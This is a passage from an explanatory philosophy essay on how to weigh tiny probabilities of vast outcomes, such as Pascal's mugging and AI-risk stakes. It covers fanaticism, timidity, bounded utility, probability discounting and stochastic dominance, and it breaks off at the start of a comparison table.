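The penalty applies to claims about AI as well as to muggers' claims. Someone who thinks her research might decide whether 10<sup>52</sup> people ever live is claiming influence that hardly any of those people could have. Hanson's reasoning implies that she should start out doubting this claim very strongly, which raises the question of whether any evidence could change her mind.

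### When strong evidence can't help

Yudkowsky raised this objection to steep penalties in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power 10<sup>100</sup>) for five dollars. You decide that the chance he can do it is less than one in a googolplex. He snaps his fingers, and a giant silhouette appears in the sky.

Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Say the silhouette is a trillion times more likely if the stranger has the power than if he doesn't. The odds against him were a googolplex to one, or 10 to the power 10<sup>100</sup>, and now they are 10 to the power (10<sup>100</sup> − 12). You should therefore still ignore him, whatever he shows you in almost every case, because the chance that you are hallucinating is always far greater than one in a googolplex.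 You would also have to reject any experiment, however careful, that implied humanity could have a large enough number of descendants.

A tiny prior doesn't always have this effect. If a friend picks a random whole number between 1 and 10<sup>100</sup> and tells you what it is, you will probably believe her, although the chance of her picking that number was only 10<sup>−100</sup>. This is reasonable because a mistaken or dishonest friend would have been just as unlikely to name it. The silhouette is different because you might well see it if you were ill or somebody was playing a trick.

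The objection is much stronger against the mugger's numbers than against the stakes usually claimed for AI. To overcome a penalty of 10<sup>−58</sup>, evidence would have to double the odds about 193 times. That is a lot of evidence for a speculative argument to provide, but many independent observations might provide it. Overcoming the penalty for a googolplex would take more than 10<sup>100</sup> doublings.

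Yudkowsky found no better prior than one that combines a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty, though he was dissatisfied with the result. He suggested that an AI faced with strong evidence for something it had considered almost impossible should reconsider its priors before applying the usual rule.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who had questioned Tallinn about the value of research on friendly AI, proposed another correction while considering how to choose between charities. An estimate that a project does a thousand times as much good as a typical one may be wrong, and a very high estimate is more likely to contain a large error. One should therefore combine the estimate with what one already knows about how much good projects usually do.

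The calculation is simple if both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let the prior have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let the estimate be *x*, with errors of standard deviation *e*. The adjusted value is an average in which the more precise figure counts for more:

(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Suppose a typical project has a value of 1, and *s* is also 1. The adjusted values are then:

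| Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

A careful estimate of 10 raises the adjusted value to 5.5, but a rough estimate of 10 barely changes it. If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, as in the last three rows, a larger estimate has less effect than a smaller one. But if the typical error stayed at 1, an estimate of 1,000 would give an adjusted value of about 500.

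The result also depends on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has such thin tails that the chance of a value more than ten standard deviations above the mean is less than 10<sup>−23</sup>. If a better study estimated a project's value at 1,000 with a typical error of only 100, the formula would give an adjusted value of 1.1. Under this prior, an error ten times the typical size is more likely than a project a thousand times as good as usual.

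A prior with a fatter tail might set the chance that a project's value exceeds *v* at 1/*v*² for any *v* above 1. One project in 10,000 would be worth more than 100, and one in a million more than 1,000. With this prior, the same study gives an adjusted value of about 970. The fatter tail may well be more realistic, because a few projects, such as the development of a vaccine, have done far more good than most. The thin tail also makes good evidence almost useless, which is the same objection Yudkowsky makes to steep penalties.

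But a prior's tails can also be too fat. If the chance of exceeding *v* falls only in proportion to 1/*v*, the expected value is infinite before anyone makes an estimate. The prizes in the St. Petersburg game follow this pattern. The chance of winning at least $1,024 is 1 in 512, and each doubling of the prize halves the chance. Keeping the expected value finite without dismissing good evidence requires a prior between these extremes, and people disagree about where it should lie.

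Karnofsky later explained that his prior concerns how good an action is compared with the alternatives, and doesn't imply that any particular vast event is improbable. Suppose one project seems to have a 10<sup>−10</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>30</sup> lives and another a 50% chance of saving one. The comparison may be wrong because the first probability is overestimated, or because it ignores how saving one person leads to help for others, which might also have a small chance of an enormous effect. He thought a charity working to prevent human extinction could still deserve support, provided it made a strong case that its work was likely to help.

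## Whether a tiny chance of a vast outcome can outweigh a sure good

Pascal's mugger exploits people who maximise expected value, but giving up that rule is not necessarily enough to escape him, because much weaker assumptions lead to the same kind of choice. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 and two charities. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run happy minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but there is a minuscule chance that this donation would make it succeed and create an enormous number of happy lives. A fanatic thinks that, however small the chance, funding the research is better if the number of lives is large enough.

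### Defining fanaticism and timidity

Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for every probability ε above zero and every finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* large enough that a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.

Every value in this definition is finite, so a fanatic can deny that anything is infinitely valuable. The definition also doesn't specify how to compare the options. If value has no upper limit, an expected-value maximiser is a fanatic, because she takes the gamble once *V* exceeds *v*/ε. A more cautious person might give *n* saved lives a utility of √*n*. She would save one person for certain rather than take an even chance of saving three, but she is also a fanatic, because she takes the gamble once *V* exceeds *v*/ε². The expected-value maximiser would forgo saving one person for certain for a one-in-a-million chance of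 saving more than a million people, while the cautious person would require a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than a trillion.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call nearly the same view recklessness and contrast it with timidity. On a timid theory, there are cases where no finite increase in a prize can make up for a slight drop in the chance of winning it. The formal definition uses a standard for when two probabilities count as close, such as differing by no more than 0.1%. A theory is timid if, however strict the standard, there are a finite payoff *x* and two close probabilities, *p* and the slightly lower *q*, such that *x* with probability *p* is no worse than any finite payoff with probability *q*.

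### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by 0.1%.

| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
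|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 37% |
| 13,809 | 10<sup>13,809</sup> | just under one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than one in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Every trade looks excellent, yet someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The general proof goes as follows:

1. Start with any sure good, *x*<sub>0</sub>, and any target probability, such as one in a million.
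2. Suppose that a large enough prize can always make up for a 0.1% cut in the chance of winning. Then there is some *x*<sub>1</sub> such that *x*<sub>1</sub> with probability 0.999 is better than *x*<sub>0</sub> for certain.
3. By the same reasoning, there is some *x*<sub>2</sub> such that *x*<sub>2</sub> with probability 0.999² is better than *x*<sub>1</sub> with probability 0.999.
4. After 13,808 such cuts the chance is still slightly above one in a million, and a final, smaller cut brings it to exactly that.
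5. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So the last gamble is better than the sure good.

Since the sure good and the target could have been anything, the conclusion is fanaticism. Slight cuts of any size would work as well as 0.1%, because a finite number of them will reach the target. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either accept timidity by rejecting step 2 or reject step 5, the principle that "better than" is transitive.

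Someone who rejects transitivity can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But the devil could then charge them a small fee to exchange the last ticket for the first, and repeat the whole series of trades.

The same three options arise for losses, which are the concern when taking precautions against catastrophe. A person who is fanatical about losses would accept any finite amount of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of something sufficiently worse. A timid person would at some point risk vastly more suffering to make suffering very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to defend than timidity about gains, because further years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

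### What each side has to accept

Timidity also has strange results when the original good was unlikely anyway. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance that a machine will save 1,000 people, and a timid person thinks no number of lives saved with a 9.9% chance would be better. If the machine is changed to save 10,000 people, but with a 1% chance of a fault that reduces this to 999, that is clearly an improvement. So is a further change to save 100,000 people, or 998 if the fault occurs. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> people and saves nobody if the fault occurs. The timid person has to reject one of these changes. If she maximises expected utility, she must think that saving ten times as many people at that step is worth at most about a hundredth of one life.

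Beckstead and Thomas show that the fanatic has trouble with games like the St. Petersburg game even if she gives up expected utility. Given a prize *x*<sub>0</sub>, she thinks there is a prize *x*<sub>1</sub> so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than *x*<sub>0</sub> for certain, a prize *x*<sub>2</sub> so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than *x*<sub>1</sub> for certain, and so on. A ticket that offers a 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> chance of each *x*<sub>*n*</sub> is then better, in her view, than every prize it could pay, so whatever she wins, she would rather have a new ticket.

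Someone who would give up any finite good for a chance, however small, of a large enough finite prize will also give it up for any chance of an infinite reward, if such rewards are possible. The same chance of an infinite reward is at least as good as the gamble she already accepts. She would change her mind only if the infinite reward were proved impossible.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

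Most people reject fanaticism because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results weaken the objection that fanaticism seems absurd, but they also give us less reason to trust the intuition that each of the devil's trades is a good one.

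Wilkinson's first positive argument is a version of the devil's trades. It relies on transitivity and on what he calls minimal trade-offs, the principle that there is some small proportional cut in probability that a large enough increase in the prize can always offset. He concedes that someone might rather give up this principle than accept fanaticism, so he adds a dilemma.

Suppose a person thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people, however large, is no better than saving 1,000 for certain. She might still prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million people to saving one for certain. If both numbers of lives are multiplied by 1,000, the choice is between a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion people and saving 1,000 for certain. She now refuses the gamble, although the probabilities and the ratio between the numbers of lives are the same. Wilkinson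 assumes that each extra life adds the same value, and he finds it incoherent for her ranking to change with the scale.

Or she might think that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large, is no better than even the smallest sure benefit. Then between one in a million and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even the smallest benefit at the higher one. If the lower probability were 5%, a 5% chance of saving a galaxy full of people would be no better than a 5.0000001% chance of curing one headache. To apply her view, she would need to know probabilities far more exactly than anyone does.

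This last possibility is very hard to accept, but ranking options differently at different scales is less obviously a mistake. A cautious person may agree that every life has equal value and still think that larger stakes call for less risk.

### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Another argument adapts an old objection to the view that a world is as good as the average life in it. The objection is that, on this view, whether having a child is good depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, although nothing we do affects them.

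Beckstead and Thomas find a similar problem with timidity. Suppose project X would create a vast number *N* of happy lives in 99.9% of cases, and project Y would create 1,000 in the other 0.1%. Suppose also that a distant galaxy we can't influence will contain 1,000 happy lives in exactly the cases where X would succeed.

| | 99.9% of cases | 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Project X | *N* | 0 |
| Project Y | 0 | 1,000 |
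| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 |
| X and galaxy | *N* + 1,000 | 0 |
| Y and galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Considered on their own, X is far better than Y. But if one includes the galaxy, the choice is between 1,000 lives for certain and a 99.9% chance of vastly more, much like the devil's first trade. Someone timid enough to refuse that trade must say that X is no better than Y because of a galaxy that neither project affects.

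To avoid this, one can adopt separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to both options never changes which is better. Separability implies fanaticism when combined with transitivity and stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some level.

### The objection of Russell and Goodsell

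In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other if the number of happy lives is all that matters. He draws on a result that Zachary Goodsell had applied to population ethics. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson gives a short version of the proof and accepts that it defeats the argument from separability.

Toss a coin. If it lands heads, project H creates lives on the pattern of the St. Petersburg game, with a 1/2 chance of two, a 1/4 chance of four and so on. If it lands tails, H creates none. Project T does the same with heads and tails reversed, so the projects are equally good. Now suppose that a distant galaxy will gain exactly as many lives as H would create, from the same tosses. The totals have these probabilities:

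| Total lives | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and galaxy | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 … |
| T and galaxy | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 … |

T is better once the galaxy is included, because it replaces a 1/2 chance of no lives with a 1/2 chance of two. Distant events therefore change the ranking.

One could save the argument for fanaticism by applying separability only to options with finitely many possible outcomes. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason for this limit, because the idea that unaffected events are irrelevant supports the full principle just as well. One could also keep the full principle by denying that more happy lives in one galaxy can always make up for a loss in another, but that rejects a different premise of the argument.

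### Wilkinson's reply

Wilkinson proposes to ignore distant events only when they are statistically independent of both options. The coin example doesn't violate this weaker principle, because the galaxy's lives depend on the same tosses as the projects. But the galaxy in the argument for fanaticism isn't independent either, so he needs another example.

One argument for the long shot relies on uncertainty about the past. Suppose a safe option adds one life for certain, and a long shot has a 1% chance of adding a vast number. For any target for the world's total value, counted in good lives minus bad ones, the safe option brings the total up to the target only if the rest of history falls exactly one life short. The long shot does so in 1% of the cases where history falls short by any amount up to the size of the prize. If one's beliefs about history cover a wide enough range, including very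 bad possibilities, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching every target. It is then better by stochastic dominance, and since history is independent of the choice, it must also be better when history is left out. The same reasoning works for any chance above zero, given enough uncertainty.

Anyone who rejects fanaticism therefore has to let her choice depend on how unsure she is about, say, the Bronze Age cities of the Indus Valley. In his earlier paper, Wilkinson argues that this leads to something even worse. She prefers the long shot now, but knows she would stop thinking it better if archaeologists settled the facts, whatever they found.

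Russell answers that fanatics have the same problem. Like Lin with her two St. Petersburg tickets, a fanatic can prefer one ticket while knowing that she will stop preferring it once she learns what it paid. If such preferences are irrational, fanaticism is false.

Wilkinson replies that the cases differ because each possible discovery about the Indus Valley adds the same amount to the value of every outcome, leaving the choice between the safe option and the long shot otherwise unchanged. Learning a ticket's payout replaces a gamble with a fixed sum, so the fanatic then faces a new choice. Wilkinson thinks that what we would conclude after a discovery should constrain our choice now only if the discovery would leave us with the same choice.

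The distinction is reasonable, but it has a drawback that Wilkinson acknowledges. Combined with stochastic dominance, his weaker principle implies nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory. Together they would forbid choosing to save one person for certain over an even chance of saving three. Anyone who thinks this cautious choice is permissible has a reason to doubt the principle.

### Timid about gains, fanatical about losses

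Some theories avoid fanaticism about gains but not about losses. In an example from Russell, the utility of *n* happy lives is −2<sup>−*n*</sup>, which rises towards zero without reaching it, so a sure gain is better than a small enough chance of any prize, however large. Adding a known number of lives in ancient Egypt multiplies every utility by the same factor, so those lives never affect a choice.

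If miserable lives count as negative numbers, however, utility falls without limit. Ten miserable lives have a utility of −1,024, and thirty have a utility of about −1.07 billion. Someone with this utility function would accept ten miserable lives for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of thirty. Russell proves that anyone who accepts a group of plausible principles, including that known and unaffected events don't matter, must be fanatical about gains, losses or both.

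### Tarsney's cycle

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices seldom set a sure good against a tiny chance of something otherwise impossible. A voter's candidate may already have a 50% chance of winning, which one vote raises very slightly. Money spent on preventing human extinction likewise makes a small change to a risk that is neither 0% nor 100%. People who find fanaticism absurd will presumably want to say the same here: a sure improvement, such as giving cash to a poor family, is better than a small enough shift in probability towards a much better outcome. Tarsney calls the view that rationality requires this preference general anti-fanaticism, and shows that it conflicts with three principles:

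1. For every outcome, there is a better one and a worse one.
2. If one outcome is better than another, one should prefer the better one for certain to the worse one for certain.
3. Preferences should not go round in a circle.

His proof works for any threshold, but it is easiest to follow with an absurdly high one. Suppose someone ignores probability shifts of up to a third. The table shows four options and three equally likely states of the world, and each number counts the improvements that an outcome has received:

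| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

From a baseline of 0, 4 and 4 improvements in the three states, A raises only the first state, from 0 to 4, while B adds one improvement in every state. She ignores a probability shift of a third, so she prefers B to A. For the same reason she prefers C to B and D to C. But A gives four improvements for certain and D gives three, so she must also prefer A to D, which makes her preferences circular. If she ignored only shifts of up to one in a million, the circle would have about a million steps.

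The argument is strong because its principles are very weak, but its scope is narrow. One can still prefer a sure good to a long shot when the choice is simply between the two, as people with bounded utility functions sometimes do. The argument also does not establish fanaticism. To derive even a weak form of fanaticism, Tarsney has to assume that people should be able to rank every pair of options, an assumption he is inclined to reject.

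He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some options unranked. Such a person could trade A for B and B for C, then refuse D because she remembers starting with A. She avoids a guaranteed loss and can act like an anti-fanatic nearly all the time. But her view gives her little guidance. If reducing a tiny risk of extinction and helping a poor family are unranked, she may do either.

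### From some vast outcome to a particular one

Every consistent position Russell considers seems strange to him, and he doesn't know which is true. But even someone who accepts fanaticism need not take any particular gamble. Fanaticism implies only that, for any chance, some prize would be large enough to outweigh a sure good. The prize on offer may be too small, and perhaps no one could ever produce one large enough.

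An expected-value maximiser would fund a project with a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of securing Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> lives rather than save one person for certain. The cautious fanatic, who values an outcome by the square root of the number of lives saved, would fund the project only if it could secure more than 10<sup>60</sup> lives. That is above Bostrom's highest estimate, so she saves the one person. Accepting fanaticism also doesn't establish the 10<sup>−30</sup> chance. Someone still has to show that the project raises the probability of the good outcome by at least that much, and that it doesn't raise the probability of an equally vast disaster by as much.

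## Decision rules that limit the weight of tiny probabilities

People who reject fanaticism need a way to stop tiny probabilities from deciding their choices. Philosophers have proposed several, and one example shows how they differ. A donor can either save one person for certain or fund a project with a probability *p* of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive and prevent the 10<sup>52</sup> lives that might follow. If she maximises the expected number of lives, she should fund the project whenever *p* is above 10<sup>−52</sup>, which includes 1 in 100, 1 in a million and 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

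### A ceiling on utility

One way is to use a bounded utility function, so that no outcome can score above a ceiling. A simple formula with a ceiling of 1 is

*U*(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + *K*)

where *n* is the number of lives saved and *K* is the number that scores half the maximum. If *K* is ten billion, the scores are:

| Lives saved | Utility | Gain from saving a billion more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
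| 10 billion | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 100 billion | 0.91 | 0.0008 |
| 1 trillion | 0.99 | 0.00001 |

Every extra life adds something, but less than the one before. Outcomes with 10<sup>52</sup> and 10<sup>58</sup> lives both score just under 1, so disputes about how many people the future could hold make almost no difference to this donor.

Saving one person has a utility of about one ten-billionth. Preventing the catastrophe has a utility of almost 1, so a probability *p* of preventing it is worth almost exactly *p*. She should therefore fund the project if *p* is above 1 in 10 billion. That includes 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, but not 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Under any utility function with a ceiling, a chance of a prize of any size is worth less than a sure good if the probability is smaller than the sure good's utility divided by the ceiling.

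The standard axioms of expected utility theory, which are rules for consistent preferences, imply that utility has a ceiling, which is why *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes bounded utility as the orthodox view in decision theory. But the axioms don't determine the ceiling's value, *K*, and it is hard to say what should. If *K* were 100,000, the donor would turn down the project if it had a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world. She would also rather save 100,000 people for certain than take a 49% chance of saving everyone alive. A ceiling low enough to dismiss such tiny chances therefore also affects choices that don't involve them.

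Raising *K* to ten billion makes such results rarer, but doesn't remove them. Suppose one plan gives a 50% chance that all eight billion people survive, and otherwise nobody does. Another gives each person a separate 40% chance, so that about 3.2 billion survive. The first plan has an expected utility of 0.22 and the second about 0.24, so the formula favours the second, even though each person is less likely to survive under that plan. Kosonen proves more generally that if the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being, a bounded theory will sometimes favour options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

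### Whether existing value counts

So far *n* has included only the people the donor saves. If utility measures how good the whole world is, *n* should also include good lives that exist whatever she does, so her choice depends on how many there are. With *N* such lives, the cutoff is about 1/(*N* + *K*). If the world already contains ten trillion good lives, perhaps on other planets, she should fund the project at any probability above about 1 in 10 trillion, a thousandth of the earlier cutoff.

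Uncertainty about existing value leads to stranger choices. Kosonen describes a choice between a large benefit if humanity's past was great and a small benefit if it was mediocre. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world already contains ten trillion good lives and a 10% chance that it contains only one billion. One programme would add a trillion lives, but only in the first case. Another would add 100 million, but only in the second. Under the formula, the second programme is worth about ten times as much as the first, even though it would add far fewer lives and is much less likely to add any.

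The donor could avoid this by counting only the difference she makes herself. But then the score depends on how people divide up the work. Two donors who each save ten billion people score half the maximum each, for a combined score equal to the maximum, while one donor who saves all twenty billion scores only two thirds of it.

With a ceiling but no floor, the donor would still be fanatical about losses, such as those from an AI that created vast numbers of miserable minds. A floor prevents this but implies that once there are enough miserable lives, adding many more makes almost no difference. In Kosonen's example, a coin toss creates a huge number of unhappy lives on heads and gives someone a lollipop on tails. With a floor, it can be worth making the number of unhappy lives on heads much larger to give out a second lollipop on tails.

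### Treating small probabilities as zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli answered his own St. Petersburg problem differently, writing in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". The philosopher Bradley Monton, who named this approach Nicolausian discounting, thinks people should follow it, while Nicholas Smith thinks they may but don't have to. In the simplest version, one assumes that no outcome with a probability below some threshold will happen, then maximises expected utility as usual.

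The proposed thresholds vary widely. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the probability of a 56-year-old man dying within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. With this threshold, only the first 13 tosses of the St. Petersburg game count, so a ticket is worth about $13. The mathematician Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. According to Kosonen, this was the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chances of dying within 24 hours, which Condorcet thought too small to worry anyone. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, which makes the ticket worth about $50, though he thinks reasonable people can set different thresholds.

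Under all three thresholds, the donor should fund the project at 1 in 100 and ignore it at 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. At 1 in a million, she should fund it under Monton's threshold but not under Buffon's or Condorcet's. The mortality figures don't show which threshold is right. Someone may sensibly ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today because worrying would do no good, and still think that removing the same chance of human extinction is worth a great deal of money.

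Any threshold also permits some fanaticism. If utility is unbounded, a discounter who uses Monton's figure will give up any sure good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize, but will refuse to give up anything for a very slightly smaller chance. A vague threshold would make this change less abrupt, but she would still accept the gambles above it.

### Dividing outcomes finely

Whether an outcome falls below the threshold can depend on how specifically one describes it. Suppose the project has a 1 in 100 chance of success, and success could lead to any of a million equally likely futures, each with a different population. Each future then has a probability of 1 in 100 million, which is below Buffon's threshold. If the donor ignores every outcome below the threshold, she ignores the whole project.

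A decision-maker could group outcomes of equal utility into one, which would stop her from splitting success according to irrelevant details such as the weather. But this doesn't help here, because futures with different populations differ in utility and would still count as separate outcomes.

A better version is tail discounting, which Kosonen describes as ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only those at the two ends. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the donor would ignore the best of the million successful futures, up to a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. That removes only a hundredth of the project's chance of success, however finely she describes the rest.

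Tail discounting also avoids a fault in simpler versions, which can fail to rank an option above one that is plainly worse. The simplest version implies that a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is no better than no ticket. Using tiny probabilities to break ties would fix this case, but not cases where each of the better option's outcomes is below the threshold. For example, a ticket might pay $10 plus a bonus of anything from one to a million cents, with every bonus equally likely. It always pays more than a plain $10 note, but each possible payment has a probability of only 1 in a million, so Buffon's threshold would exclude all of them.

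### Paying to keep what one already has

Even tail discounting violates independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Under independence, if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that what you get otherwise is the same. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that violating this axiom exposes discounters to money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes these as situations in which people pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices they would face.

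Suppose a discounter who uses Buffon's threshold must choose between saving one person for certain and taking a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million. She takes the chance, because its probability is above the threshold and it saves an expected thousand lives. Now suppose she gets this choice only if she first wins a draw with a 1 in 100 chance. Before the draw, her chance of saving a million is 1 in 100,000, which she ignores, so she prefers the 1 in 100 chance of saving one person.

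She can lose money as follows:

1. She holds a ticket that will save one person if she wins the draw.
2. She knows that if she wins, someone will offer to replace the rescue with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million people, and that she will accept.
3. Before the draw, accepting that offer looks like a mistake to her, because it turns her ticket into a 1 in 100,000 chance that she ignores.
4. She therefore pays a small fee now to cancel the offer.

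She has paid to keep her original ticket, which she could have kept for free by refusing the offer when it came. Foreseeing the problem doesn't protect her, because it leads her to pay.

She could avoid the fee by resolving now to refuse the later offer and sticking to that plan. But if she won the draw, she would have to turn down an option she then considered about a thousand times better. Kosonen examines several ways of avoiding exploitation and concludes that this money pump makes discounting less plausible. Bounded utility avoids this problem because someone who maximises expected utility always satisfies independence.

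### Dominance under background uncertainty

A third approach uses stochastic dominance instead of ceilings or thresholds, comparing options by their chances of reaching each level of value. Almost everyone accepts this principle, which Tarsney illustrates with two tickets for the same coin toss. One pays $1 on heads and the other pays $2 on tails. The second ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, but it still dominates the first, because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the second can pay $2.

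Tarsney proposes that an option is rational if and only if no available alternative dominates it. By itself, this rule permits too much. It would allow someone to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option gives a slightly better chance of saving anyone.

The rule becomes much stricter for someone who cares about the total value in the world and doesn't know how much already exists. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of saving two people and a 50% chance of killing one. On its own, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing certainly avoids a death. But the total also includes the unknown value of the rest of the world. For any target total, the gamble lifts the total to the target if it succeeds and the rest of the world is no more than two lives short. It drops the total below the target if it fails and the rest of the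 world met the target with less than one life to spare.

Success and failure are equally likely, but success helps over a range of totals twice as wide as the range over which failure hurts. As long as neighbouring totals are about equally probable, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given target, so anyone this uncertain about the rest of the world has to take it.

The argument doesn't work if probabilities drop too steeply from one total to the next. Tarsney thinks such a drop would be unreasonable, because we have no evidence that makes one exact total for the universe far more likely than a total one life higher.

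A fairly small amount of uncertainty makes the rule agree closely with expected value in ordinary cases. Tarsney considers someone who is 95% confident that the value of the rest of the world is within 500 lives of zero. She can take a gamble with a 50% chance of killing one person and a probability *p* of saving two. Expected value favours the gamble if *p* is above 25%, and dominance requires it above about 25.2%. If success would instead save 2,000 people, expected value favours the gamble above 0.025%, but dominance requires it only above 0.3%, a probability twelve times as high.

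### Where long shots become optional

The gap widens for the most extreme long shots. Suppose the donor is 50% confident that the value of the rest of the world lies within a range a billion lives wide, and take a target in the middle of that range. The chance that the world is short of the target by one life or less is about 1 in 2 billion, so saving one person raises the probability of reaching it by about that much. The project can help only if it succeeds and the world is below the target, which has a probability of about *p*/2. If *p* is less than about 1 in a billion, saving one person gives a better chance of reaching the target, however many lives the project would save.

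Below that probability, neither option dominates the other, so the donor may choose either. Saving one person doesn't dominate the project because the project gives a better chance of reaching very high targets. Above the cutoff, Tarsney finds that dominance will generally require her to fund the project, as it does at 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. The size of the prize barely affects the cutoff, provided the prize is much larger than the range of uncertainty.

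The cutoff is roughly one divided by the width of that range, so greater uncertainty lowers it. Tarsney considers a billion lives a safe minimum for the width. If it were 10<sup>40</sup> lives, the donor would have to fund the project even at a probability of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. No one knows of an upper limit on the size of the universe. Tarsney doesn't regard such results as an objection, because he thinks that if a gamble that looks fanatical turns out to be dominant, we have a much better argument for taking it than before.

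Under this rule, the donor's choice depends on how unsure she is about things she can't affect, a drawback Wilkinson also found in rejecting fanaticism. If astronomers greatly reduced her uncertainty about life in other galaxies, a project she had been required to fund could become optional, even though its chance of success and its benefits had not changed.

The other weakness is that dominance gives no guidance when neither option dominates the other. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to leave all such options unranked, and treats dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. The rule could permit a donor to choose either of two extreme long shots, even if she knew that the one with the larger prize was a thousand times less likely to work.

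### Setting formal theory aside

Beckstead and Thomas argued that anyone offered the devil's trades must be fanatical, be timid, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, suggests another option, to stop expecting a formal theory to cover every case. He regards decision theory as a tool for certain kinds of choice, and thinks people can decline to use it without being irrational. Physicists similarly rely on both quantum mechanics and general relativity, although nobody has reconciled them, and it is reasonable not to apply both to every problem.

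Schwitzgebel thinks the theory breaks down below some level of improbability, and that we may then disregard its results. He previously advocated a version of Nicolausian discounting, but he now says that he doesn't want a precise threshold and doesn't think one is available. He would treat the extremely distant future similarly, because he thinks our actions probably have infinitely many good and bad effects.

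Ignoring the extremely distant future might remove most of the 10<sup>52</sup> lives from the donor's calculation. If the project has a 1 in 100 chance of success, it would still save an expected 80 million of the people now alive, so she should fund it. At 1 in a million, it would save an expected 8,000. At 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, she may ignore the calculation and has to use her own judgement.

The obvious objection is that this proposal is arbitrary. If the theory has no definite limits, a person could say it didn't apply whenever she disliked the answer. Two donors might disagree about whether a 1 in a trillion chance was too small for the theory to apply, and neither could use the proposal to persuade the other.

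In a comment on Schwitzgebel's essay, the philosopher Richard Chappell worries that Schwitzgebel's approach is a cop-out. Anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will be fanatical, timid or non-transitive, whether or not she writes her dispositions down as a theory. Chappell concludes that if anything breaks down in these cases, the idea that there is a right answer does too, not only the formal theory.

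Schwitzgebel replies that it is reasonable not to commit oneself in advance. If the devil really appeared, the event would upset his beliefs about the world so much that he can't tell now what he ought to do. He also doubts that he understands an offer of 10<sup>500</sup> years of life, since he isn't sure that the person living at the end of it would still be him. His uncertainty is a good reason not to decide now how to answer the devil, but it is less help to a donor who has to choose between charities this year.

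### Four rules applied to one project

The table gives each rule's verdict on the donor's choice, with the expected number of lives for comparison. The ceiling uses *K* = ten billion, and the range of uncertainty is a billion lives wide.

| Rule | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
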